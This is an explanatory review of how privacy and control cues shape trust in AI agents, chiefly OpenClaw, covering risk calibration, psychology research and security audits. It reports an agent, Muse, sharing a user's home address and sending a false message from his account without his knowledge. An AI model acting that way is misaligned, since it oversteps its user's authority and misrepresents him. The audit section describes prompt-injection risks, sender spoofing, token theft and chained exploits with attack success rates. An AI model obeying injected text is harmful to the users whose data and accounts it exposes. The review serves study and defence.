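# How privacy and control features affect trust in AI agents, and whether that trust fits the risk

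## What privacy and control cues are, and what it means for trust to fit the risk

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending mail or editing files. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary chatbots through the example of a software bug. A chatbot returns corrected code for the user to inspect, while an agent changes the project's files, tests the new version and saves it in the user's name, giving the user few chances to step in. An agent that misreads the request can delete work the user cannot recover, where a chatbot would give a poor answer.

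People have reasons to hesitate before giving an agent the access it needs to be useful, and many makers respond with privacy cues and control cues. A privacy cue is a visible feature or statement suggesting that data are protected, such as "stored on your device" or "encrypted". A control cue suggests that the user is in charge, such as a settings page, an approval prompt, or the option to run the software oneself. Most of these cues point to some real protection, but each protection covers only particular dangers, and a user may read the cue as a sign that the agent is safe in general.

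### OpenClaw

The best-known agent with these cues is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. He writes in the announcement of its current name that it began as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay and was then named Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers objected. It was called Moltbot for three days in January 2026 before becoming OpenClaw. A non-profit foundation now looks after it.

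The project had just over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was renamed and, according to Ma and colleagues, more than 370,000 by August 2026. Their keyword search for its three most recent names found 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments written in under three months. OpenClaw's home page cites a magazine profile that mentions half a million systems running it. None of these figures measures the number of active users.

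*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of OpenClaw and how they work together. For example, when a user asks over WhatsApp for a summary of the week's mail, the message passes through WhatsApp's servers to the gateway, a program that stays running on the user's machine and links chat apps to the agent. Another component, the runtime, combines the message with earlier conversation and standing instructions and sends it all to a language model. The model returns either a reply or a call for a tool, such as one that opens the mailbox, fills in a web form or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until there is an answer to send. The gateway keeps a transcript that later sessions can use. Add-ons called skills, which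 outsiders may write, extend what the agent can do.

### Five properties that need not come together

Local storage means keeping files, memory or logs on the user's own machine, wherever the model runs. Local inference means running the model on the user's machine. Self-hosting means installing and running the agent software on a machine the user administers. Open source means that anyone may read and reuse the code, whether or not anyone has checked it. An approval prompt is a request for the user's consent before the agent acts.

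A product can have any of these without the others. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* states that not all data stay local. Sessions, memory files and settings are stored on the gateway's machine, but prompts go to whichever company runs the model, and the chat platforms store messages on their own servers. Choosing a local model keeps the prompts local, but the chat platforms still store the messages. With a cloud model, text from some of the local files also leaves the machine, because the software copies those files, including one that sets the assistant's voice and personality, into the model's context, by default up to 60,000 characters in all.

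The word "local" is ambiguous elsewhere too. Anthropic describes its coding agent Claude Code as running locally, then immediately explains that it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted in transit. This encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the text, but the company at the other end still receives it. "Self-hosted" is similarly ambiguous because the machine a user administers may be a rented server in a data centre, in which case the "local" session history is stored on the hosting company's hardware.

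Control cues can also appear without self-hosting. Meta's agent Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but the user can see the browser it works in. A self-hosted agent, meanwhile, may act without asking permission. According to OpenClaw's security guide as of May 2026, the default for a single trusted user was to run commands on the host machine without approval prompts, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for convenience. On OpenClaw's page about approvals, they warn that turning prompts on reduces the risk of accidental execution but does not make the file system read-only.

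### What makers promise

Marketing tends to conflate these properties. Steinberger's announcement used the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." and contrasted OpenClaw with services that keep data on someone else's servers. By October 2026, OpenClaw's home page opened with the reassurance "Open source · Runs on your machine · Nobody's business model". Further down, the same page listed, under "Full System Access", the ability to read and write files and run shell commands, with or without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach).

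Some of the promises are narrow and precise. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the only thing the software sends on its own is a daily check for a newer version. OpenClaw's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that its phone apps send data to the gateway the user has chosen and not to a central OpenClaw cloud. Both statements concern what the project receives. The promise in OpenClaw's general FAQ that with local models "all data can stay on your device" is easier to misread, because it is true only for someone who also gives up the outside chat apps and online services that make up much of the product's appeal.

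Meta and OpenAI make privacy promises for agents that run in the cloud. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in August 2026 for a fully private mode that even Meta could not see into. In late September, Meta's agent Muse did not yet have this mode, and Meta could train its models on users' interactions unless they opted out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced a rival agent called dots, aiming to set a new standard for privacy in frontier AI. Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, says OpenAI spent launch day indirectly criticizing Muse, which Zuckerberg had himself presented as a safer alternative to OpenClaw. Fried says the companies have a commercial reason to promise privacy, because a personal agent is close to useless unless people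 feel able to hand over their email, finances and health data. If the promises work as intended, people will delegate more to these agents, but whether they should depends on what else can go wrong.

### Four sources of harm

The first source is the provider's use of data. A company that receives prompts or files may use them to train models or target advertising, or may keep them longer than the user expects. Usually more than one company is involved, because the model provider, the chat platform and any hosting firm each see part of the traffic.

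Outside attackers are the second source of risk. Jin and colleagues list the ways they can reach an agent: a message sent through a chat channel, a web page or document that the agent will read, a malicious skill, a device posing as one of the user's own, or another person on a shared installation. Several of these rely on prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a page, message or file for an instruction. An attacker may only need to put text where the agent will read it, without breaking into anything. Attackers aim to redirect the agent's work, extract data or cause damage, for example by deleting files. In the January 2026 announcement, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

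The third risk is the agent's own errors and overreach, meaning actions or access to data that the task did not require. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived late at night. Whether sharing the address was overreach is debatable, since a buyer who collects in person needs one, but the message was plainly false. The harm involved no intruder and did not come from Meta's use of stored data, so a private mode that shut Meta out would not have stopped the buyer from coming to Robb's home.

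The fourth source is misconfiguration by the user. OpenClaw's developers supply a command that checks an installation for common mistakes, and their security guide ranks which to fix first. The top priority is an agent that strangers can message while its tools are switched on, followed by a gateway that the public internet can reach. Some mistakes are harder to see, such as configuring a sandbox without turning it on, or keeping the agent's supposedly local files in a folder that syncs to a cloud service. OpenClaw's *Security* says the software "ships with conservative defaults". On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. The same page lists exceptions, including packaged container versions that listen on an exposed address by default. Technical audits have measured the effects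 of such weaknesses in practice.

The sources interact. OpenClaw stores transcripts locally, where the project can't read them, but any program or person with access to the files can. The table shows how common cues relate to the four sources, assuming each feature works as its makers describe.

| Cue | Provider's use of data | Outside attackers | Agent's errors or overreach | User's misconfiguration |
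|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Less data at rest with companies; text sent to a cloud model still leaves | No central store to breach, but a full record for anyone who enters the machine | No direct effect | File permissions, backups and synced folders become the user's job |
| Local inference | Takes the model provider out; chat platforms and online services remain | Injected text still reaches the model | No direct effect; a weaker model may err more | More to set up |
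| Open source | Outsiders can check what the program sends | Outsiders can find and report flaws, if they look; attackers can read the code too | Little effect on the model's judgement | No direct effect |
| Self-hosting | Takes the agent maker's servers out | The user takes over the defence | No direct effect | Much more room for mistakes |
| Approval prompts | Little effect, unless the prompt covers sending data | Can stop an injected command, if the user spots it | Can stop a wrong action, if the user spots it | The user may loosen the setting or switch it off |
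| Opt-out from training | Ends one use of the data | No effect | No effect | The user has to find the setting |

Most of the gains are in the provider column. Only approval prompts directly address the agent's own errors, and they depend on someone reading them. Local inference may even make the agent more vulnerable to hostile instructions. OpenClaw's developers recommend that any agent with tools use a modern model trained to resist such instructions, and a model small enough for a home computer may be worse at resisting them.

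Preferring local software can still be reasonable. Someone who objects to what companies do with private correspondence removes much of that concern by running an agent with a local model and a local interface, and may reasonably give the agent more access as a result. If they kept a folder of medical letters from the agent only because the provider would see it, it is sensible to open the folder to the agent once the provider no longer can. But they would be wrong to also take the local label as evidence that the agent will not send the letters to the wrong person.

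### Calibrated trust and the test for a cue

The standard account of when trust is warranted comes from research on autopilots, process control and other automation. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little leave a capable system unused.

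Lee and See add two concepts that matter for cues, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a user trusts a well-configured agent and a badly configured one equally, that trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system, or changes with the circumstances. Someone may rightly trust an agent to keep its logs on the laptop but distrust its judgement about strangers on a marketplace. When a privacy cue raises trust in everything the agent does, that trust has spread beyond the function the cue describes. Trust in an agent has to be compared with more than its capability, because a competent agent can still leak data or obey an attacker. Calibrated trust here means trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is for the task at hand.

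Any cue can therefore be tested by asking whether it changes perceived risk by more than it changes actual risk. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad the user thinks harm would be. Actual risk is the expected harm, given how the system is built, configured and used. As an invented example, suppose a hosted agent carries 100 units of expected harm: 40 from the provider's use of data, 25 from attackers, 25 from the agent's errors and 10 from misconfiguration. Self-hosting it with a cloud model cuts the harm from the provider's use of data to 15 but raises the harm from misconfiguration to 20, so the total falls to 85. A user who correctly put the hosted version at 100 and puts the self-hosted one at 50 believes risk has fallen by 50 units, when it has fallen by 15.

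The test concerns how much a person's risk estimate changes, and a change that is too large can still leave the estimate more accurate. A second user, who first put the hosted agent's risk at 150 and now puts the self-hosted agent's at 90, has overreacted to the cue but ended up close to the true risk. Showing that people trust too much therefore requires knowing their initial estimates and the real risk, as well as whether a label reassured them.

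### From a cue to a harm

The claim that reassuring features lead people into danger depends on three conditions. First, the feature has to lower perceived risk by more than it lowers actual risk. Second, the lower perceived risk has to lead people to grant wider permissions, delegate more important tasks or put less effort into oversight. Third, that change in behaviour has to cause more harm than the feature prevents.

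Each link can hold while the next one fails. A user may believe that a self-hosted agent is safer and still give it only the access that the task requires. Another may give an agent access to a whole mailbox, and the agent may happen to make no serious mistake. Users' behaviour also affects the actual risk, because an agent with more permissions can do more damage. A fair test of the first link therefore has to keep permissions fixed.

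The links need different evidence. Technical audits can establish what a feature protects, but not how users interpret it. Surveys and interviews can record beliefs, though what people say they would hand over only weakly predicts what they do. The cleanest test of the first link would be to show people the same agent under different labels with its real risk unchanged, and no experiment appears to have done this yet for "local", "open source" or "self-hosted". Older experiments on disclosure are relevant to the first two links by analogy, including those behind the control paradox (the finding that people given more control over releasing information may expose themselves to more risk). Testing the third link requires either comparing incident records with how much access each user gave the agent and how much they checked its work, or planting faults in an agent's work and counting how many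 the reassured users miss.

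## Theories of why a cue changes perceived risk more than actual risk

Psychologists and economists have described four ways a real but narrow protection can lead people to take too much risk. They developed these explanations for lotteries, social networks, websites and cars, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Illusion of control, narrow attention and mental shortcuts each explain why someone might lower their estimate of a risk too far. Risk compensation explains why someone might take more risk even when their estimate is correct. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a reminder that corrects inattention would do little for someone who already knows the risk and accepts it.

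### Illusion of control

Langer (1975) defined the illusion of control as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds warrant. In games of skill, people do better when they choose well, get involved, know the equipment and size up the competitor. Langer predicted that when a game of chance has the same features, people feel the confidence of a skilled player, although nothing they do affects the result.

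*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known experiments on the illusion of control. Langer let 27 office workers choose a $1 lottery ticket and gave 26 others a ticket without a choice. Just before the draw, she asked each of them how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

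Clark and Wohl also describe an experiment that bears more directly on perceived danger, in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who believed a dial let them reduce the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing.

Someone who self-hosts an agent chooses the machine, spends hours on the settings and gets to know the files. That work affects some risks, such as whether strangers can message the agent, but not whether the model misreads an email. Under Langer's account, the user would feel safer about both. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups identical agents, with one group installing the software themselves and the other getting it already installed. If the illusion of control explains the effect, the group that installed the software should rate the agent's own errors as less likely.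 If people are only reacting to the word "self-hosted", the two groups should give the same ratings.

The evidence for the part of Langer's theory about choice is now weak. Kühberger and three colleagues ran four replication experiments in 1995 and none succeeded, according to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants either picked three numbers on a die or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who picked gave an average rating of 5.49, and those who received random numbers gave 5.45. Choice raised people's confidence only when it improved their odds, except in a few experiments where people estimated the chance that a box held a prize.

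In those experiments, people who chose a box rated it slightly more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues then asked other participants to estimate the odds before any box had an owner, and found that 26% to 33% already thought the boxes unequal, despite being told otherwise. These people picked the box they favoured, so their choice reflected a belief they already held. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the test with 3,064 people. About 22% gave unequal odds, whether they had chosen their box or received it at random. General superstition, such as faith in horoscopes, predicted the error much better than choosing the box did.

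Clark and Wohl reply that Langer never treated choice as the only cause of the illusion, and that lottery players often choose numbers because they already think them special. Klusowski and colleagues leave open whether involvement, familiarity or competition could cause it. People who self-host an agent are closely involved in running it and familiar with it, so the failed replications do not rule out the effect for agents. They do raise a problem for surveys that find self-hosters confident, because people who already thought self-hosting safe are more likely to have taken it up. Only random assignment, or measuring confidence before and after installation, could separate that earlier belief from an effect of installing the agent.

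### Attention to the nearest control

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012), in *Misplaced Confidences*, offer an explanation that works even if people don't overestimate their control. They distinguish between the release of information, other people's access to it, and how those people use it. Most of the harm comes from use, but the person sharing the information usually controls only its release and perhaps who sees it. On Facebook, for example, users could set in detail who saw a post, but had very little say over what a friend or an outside app did with it.

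According to Brandimarte and colleagues, people focus on the control most readily available to them for three reasons. They often fail to think conditionally, so they do not ask what will happen to their information if they release it. Their attention is limited, and a prominent setting uses some of it up. They also tend to overestimate how much their own actions matter relative to other people's. Having control over the release of information then reassures them about how it will be used, and they disclose more, as students did in the team's experiments.

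With an agent, releasing information means granting access to a mailbox or folder. Use includes what the model provider does with the text and what the agent does with it later, such as when a stranger's message arrives. A permissions page draws the user's attention to granting access. An approval prompt narrows that attention to a single command, even before the user tires of answering prompts.

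If attention is the cause, a reminder should help even when it contains nothing new. Some users can correctly say, when asked, that their local agent sends its prompts to a cloud model, but according to this theory they give that fact too little weight when they decide what to share. A line of text stating it at that moment should make them more cautious. Users who never knew the fact would also respond to the line, but because they learned something from it, so an experiment testing this theory has to measure what users know before showing them the reminder.

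### Mental shortcuts

A label can reassure users even if they install nothing and control no settings. In *Online Privacy Heuristics that Predict Information Disclosure*, Sundar, Kim and colleagues (2020) propose that each interface cue triggers a particular rule of thumb, which gives the user a reason to share information. In Penn State's account of the research, Sundar says the team identified 12 such appeals. One relies on the bandwagon rule, that if most others reveal their information, it is safe to do the same. Others rely on a sense of control, an operator's openness about its practices, or the belief that a machine handles secrets more safely than a person would.

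The rules of thumb came partly from focus groups. *User Disbelief in Privacy Paradox* (Gambino, Kim and colleagues, 2016) asked participants to explain their own behaviour online. They had often acted with little thought, and some were surprised when confronted with what they had done. Sundar and colleagues then surveyed 786 people about what they would disclose in common online situations. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and people who endorse a rule of thumb may use it to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

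An "open source" label might lead a user to infer that an agent is generally safe from a narrow protection, which is that outsiders can look for flaws in the code. Judging the whole agent would take hours, so the user might instead consider an easier question, such as whether its makers seem to have something to hide. If they don't, the user may also trust the agent on matters that open code has little bearing on, such as whether it will send a message to the wrong person. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low specificity.

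If this account is right, the label should lower estimates of unrelated harms even among people who have only read about the agent. The effect should shrink when people have the time and knowledge to consider each harm separately. A reminder about one neglected danger, such as prompt injection, should correct the estimate for that danger but leave the rest of the favourable impression in place.

### Risk compensation

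Risk compensation can occur without any misjudgement. A driver weighs the gain from going faster against the chance of a crash and the harm it would do. A seat belt reduces that harm, so the driver may trade some of the added safety for a quicker journey. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument in a 1975 article on car safety rules. The rules required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

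In a 1975 article, Peltzman compared the actual highway death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without car safety rules. Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that a research assistant who ran the numbers could find no benefit. The article's most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Peltzman argued that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. His longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), was more cautious about behaviour, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

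Other researchers soon disputed how large the effect was. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures, while several other studies had found that belts and design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

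The best support for a full offset comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers earn their living by going as fast as they dare, so the effect is probably strongest among them. For ordinary motorists, a partial offset fits the evidence better than a full one.

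Figures from road safety cannot be applied to AI agents. Drivers who speed up notice the speed and sometimes have a near miss, but users who give an agent wider permissions may see no sign of the added danger for months. On the other hand, many users may have no further tasks for an agent and leave its permissions as they are.

A well-informed user who compensates for a safeguard should do more of only the activities it makes less risky. Such a user might reasonably let an agent with local storage keep more sensitive notes, but local storage is no reason to let the agent send mail unsupervised. Users who relax about mail as well are probably misjudging the risk. A stronger theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people aim for a roughly constant level of total risk, so they might respond to a safeguard by taking more risk in any activity. Under either theory, a safeguard that users never notice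 should not change their behaviour.

### A worked example

The units here are invented and unrelated to those in the earlier example. Suppose an agent is expected to cause 15 units of harm a year: 4 from the provider's use of data, 6 from injected instructions and 5 from the agent's own errors. Moving to a local version cuts the provider's share by 75%, from 4 to 1, so the true total falls from 15 to 12.

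A user who takes "local" as a sign of general safety applies the same 75% cut to every source of harm and believes the total is 3.75. This reassures the user, who then grants the agent enough new access to double the harm from injected instructions and from errors. For simplicity, assume the provider's share stays at 1.

| | Provider | Injected instructions | Agent's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
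| Hosted agent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Local agent, same access | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Local agent, as the user sees it | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Local agent, wider access | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Wider access, as the user sees it | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The user now thinks the risk has fallen from 15 to 6.5, when it has risen from 15 to 23. The local version removes 3 units of risk, and injected instructions and errors together account for 11, so a rise of about 27% in those two harms (3 divided by 11) would cancel the benefit, even if access did not double.

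The effects of misjudgement and compensation also multiply. A user who understood the figures and wanted to return to a total of 15 would add 3 units of harm. A user who believed the total was 3.75 and had the same target would expand access about fivefold, raising the true total to 57.

The result depends heavily on how much of the harm comes from the provider. If the provider accounted for 10 of the 15 units and everything else for 5, the same 75% cut would save 7.5 units, and the other harms would have to rise by 150% to cancel that saving. A user can also be right to accept a total of 23, if they know that doubling the access adds 11 units of harm and they value the extra help at more than 11.

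### The case for relying on cues

People who rely on cues may be doing the best they can with the information they have. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone (2026) makes a closely related argument about why people who express concern about online privacy still give up their data for small rewards. A common explanation is temptation, in which an immediate reward outweighs a later harm that the person would rather avoid. Cofone instead points to structural uncertainty, meaning that people cannot know what companies collect, what they will do with it or what harm will follow.

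The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both can produce a reversal of preferences. Someone may take $100 today over $150 in a year, yet prefer $150 in fifteen months to $100 in three months. They could be tempted by immediate money, or they could be responding rationally to uncertainty about whether the later payment will arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that whoever owes the later payment is equally likely to be sound or shaky. A sound payer never fails, and a shaky one has a 50% chance of failing each year. The chance of losing the payment in the first year is 25%. If the payer survives that year, the probability that it is sound rises to two in three, and the chance of losing the payment in the second year drops to about 17%. A rational person therefore discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future. If the risk were known and constant, the discount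 would be the same every year.

The effort of protecting privacy is immediate and certain, such as an hour spent on settings, while the harm is remote and its likelihood unknown. Cofone cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets would take 201 hours a year. A visible cue is useful under these conditions. Cofone points to earlier experiments in which people preferred more protective websites, and would pay more to use them, once the privacy information was easy to see.

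Cofone's argument can be extended. A company that takes the trouble to keep files on the user's machine may also be more careful about its sandbox and default settings. If companies that are careful about one feature tend to be careful about others, a user who sees "local" can reasonably lower every risk estimate a little. The user in the worked example would then be right to lower the estimates, but would have lowered them by the wrong amount.

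Cofone tested whether temptation or uncertainty better explains people's privacy choices. In the study, 357 people in the United States completed a short survey and could choose between a $7 Starbucks voucher that put their name and favourite drink on a promotional website and a $5 voucher that involved no disclosure. They could also wait a week and choose after receiving more details about the website by email. All the vouchers arrived on the same later date, so nobody faced an immediate reward. Cofone reasoned that people who fear their own temptation would pay to commit early to the private voucher, while people who lack information would pay to keep the choice open.

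| Condition | Chose private voucher at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost either way (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility over commitment and that uncertainty was the main reason. The data support this only weakly. Most of the apparent preference comes from the jump to 61%, but in that condition waiting also brought a voucher worth $1 more, so anyone who wanted more money had a reason to wait. A cleaner comparison is between the 14% who paid a dollar to wait (17 people) and the 10% who paid a dollar to lock in privacy (12 people), a difference that chance could easily produce. Cofone acknowledges that these numbers are small and that the experiment does not rule out other biases.

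The experiment also did not vary any privacy label, so it cannot show whether people read such labels correctly. Another finding that Cofone cites suggests that many do not. Over half of Americans think that any company with a privacy policy is barred from trading their data, whatever the policy says. Cofone attributes such errors to how hard it is to get information, and may well be right. But a user who acts on a false belief will share too much, even if the belief was reasonable in their circumstances.

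### Are certified websites safer?

By Bayes' rule, a cue should raise people's trust in a product only if trustworthy products are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether the privacy seals that websites display to reassure visitors meet this condition.

Adverse selection can reverse that inequality. It occurs when one side of a market knows its own quality, the other side does not, and the worst cases have the most reason to take part. Bad drivers, for instance, want more car insurance than good drivers. A dubious website likewise has much to gain from a seal, because visitors might otherwise stay away. If the certifier checks little, the seal costs a dubious site no more than an honest one, so dubious sites apply in disproportionate numbers.

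Edelman compared members of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with non-members among about half a million popular websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited them automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a different email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

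| Sites | Untrustworthy | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The association remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test. TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on members' own descriptions of their practices. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and its members did better, although with only three untrustworthy sites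 the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion after an early version of the study appeared. The company said that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every certified site had to make changes first. These changes could have improved every certified site without making certified sites better than others, if they had started out worse.

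A stronger objection is that Edelman measured things TRUSTe never promised. TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy policies and didn't limit the volume of email or bundled advertising software, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors seem to take a seal as a sign of good business practice in general. The study doesn't establish whether the seal was accurate about privacy policies, but it shows that visitors who took a TRUSTe seal as a sign of good practice in general were misled.

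The labels "local" and "open source" have an advantage over a seal because someone with the right skills can check whether the files stay on the disk or the code is public. But inferring from these labels that the developer is careful in general has the same problem as relying on TRUSTe's seal. Publishing code is no harder for a careless developer than for a careful one, and leaving storage to the user saves both the expense of running servers. By Edelman's condition, the labels justify a lower estimate of the risk from injected instructions or agent errors only if agents that handle those dangers well carry the labels more often than agents that handle them badly.

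## Technical audits of local, open-source and self-hosted agents

Much of the technical evidence on how well local and open-source agents resist attackers and avoid mistakes is about OpenClaw, because its code and security flaws are public. Flaw reports and laboratory attacks show what can go wrong and how easily, but they do not measure how much harm a typical user should expect. That also depends on how often attackers try and how much access the user has granted.

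### Self-hosting

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted the 470 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the second half of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more followed by mid-April.

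| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Link chat apps, the agent and the user's devices | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | Take in messages and check who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command rules | Decide which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | Turn the model's decisions into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent's tools | 39 | 8.3% |
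| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by outsiders | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | | 6 | 1.3% |

Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and the chat channels, which control who can reach the agent. The company is responsible for securing this access when it hosts the agent, but users who self-host must do it themselves, and they depend on settings that may not work as they appear to.

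The list of allowed senders was one such setting. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, an owner could allow the account with the permanent ID "alice". OpenClaw also accepted a match on the display name, which anyone can change, so another person on the service could rename themselves alice and give the agent orders. On Telegram, if the real Alice gave up her username, whoever claimed it next inherited her access. Thirteen advisories record this mistake across different chat apps. An owner who had filled in the list carefully would have believed, with good reason but wrongly, that they controlled who could use the agent.

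Malicious websites could also reach OpenClaw when it ran on the user's own machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that researchers at the security company DepthFirst found in late January 2026. OpenClaw's browser control page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it and sent it the user's stored access token. With one click from the user, a malicious website could collect the token and take full control of the gateway. Refusing outside connections would not have stopped the theft, because the user's own browser made the connection. The developers fixed the flaw shortly before it became public on February 3.

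Suwansathit and colleagues also describe how an attacker could combine flaws from three advisories, each rated moderate or high, to go from a single tool call to running code on the owner's machine without logging in. They argue that such attack chains will keep appearing because each part of OpenClaw enforces its own trust rules, so fixing one part leaves the others unchanged.

The count of 470 does not show that OpenClaw is more dangerous than a hosted rival. The project became popular, and so drew security researchers, before it had a mature process for handling their reports. A company that runs a closed agent can also repair many flaws on its own servers without announcing them. The count also understates the danger of prompt injection. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the project usually closes a report without action if it shows only prompt injection, with no bypass of a login,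 policy or sandbox. The developers reason that no software boundary has failed when a model follows injected instructions, but the user is still harmed if the agent forwards their mail to a stranger. The 11 advisories about the model's context therefore provide almost no evidence of how often injected instructions succeed.

Attack tests come closer to measuring that. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that about 55% of its attacks on QClaw, one of the variants, succeeded. All 14 attempts at basic reconnaissance worked, such as listing user accounts or reading the command history. Attempts to obtain credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time, and attempts to send data out 80%. Attempts to break in from outside succeeded only 27.3% of the time, and destructive attacks 13.3%. The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks the testers chose, but QClaw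 was much better at resisting break-ins and damage than at protecting the machine's data once an attacker could direct the agent.

Self-hosting also requires owners to keep up with updates. OpenClaw's community manager, Hannes Rudolph, wrote in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026) that the project shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before that update, about one every two days. A hosted service can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but a self-hosted agent stays vulnerable until its owner installs the new version.

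### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is still off by default, and the agent still runs commands on the host machine without asking. OpenClaw's FAQ explains that the agent starts in a workspace folder but can work outside it. If the owner turns sandboxing on, the standard container has no network access, cannot alter its own system files and runs without administrator rights.

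The developers justify the open default by describing OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. That assumption doesn't cover the text the agent reads, which may come from an attacker.

Version 2.0 changed more about stored credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other accounts. Before the update, the Cloud Security Alliance rated OpenClaw's storage of these in unencrypted files a critical threat. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, owners could instead keep a credential elsewhere, such as in a password manager, and put only a pointer to it in the settings file. They had to opt in for each credential, and the agent could still use its ordinary file tools to open any copy left behind.

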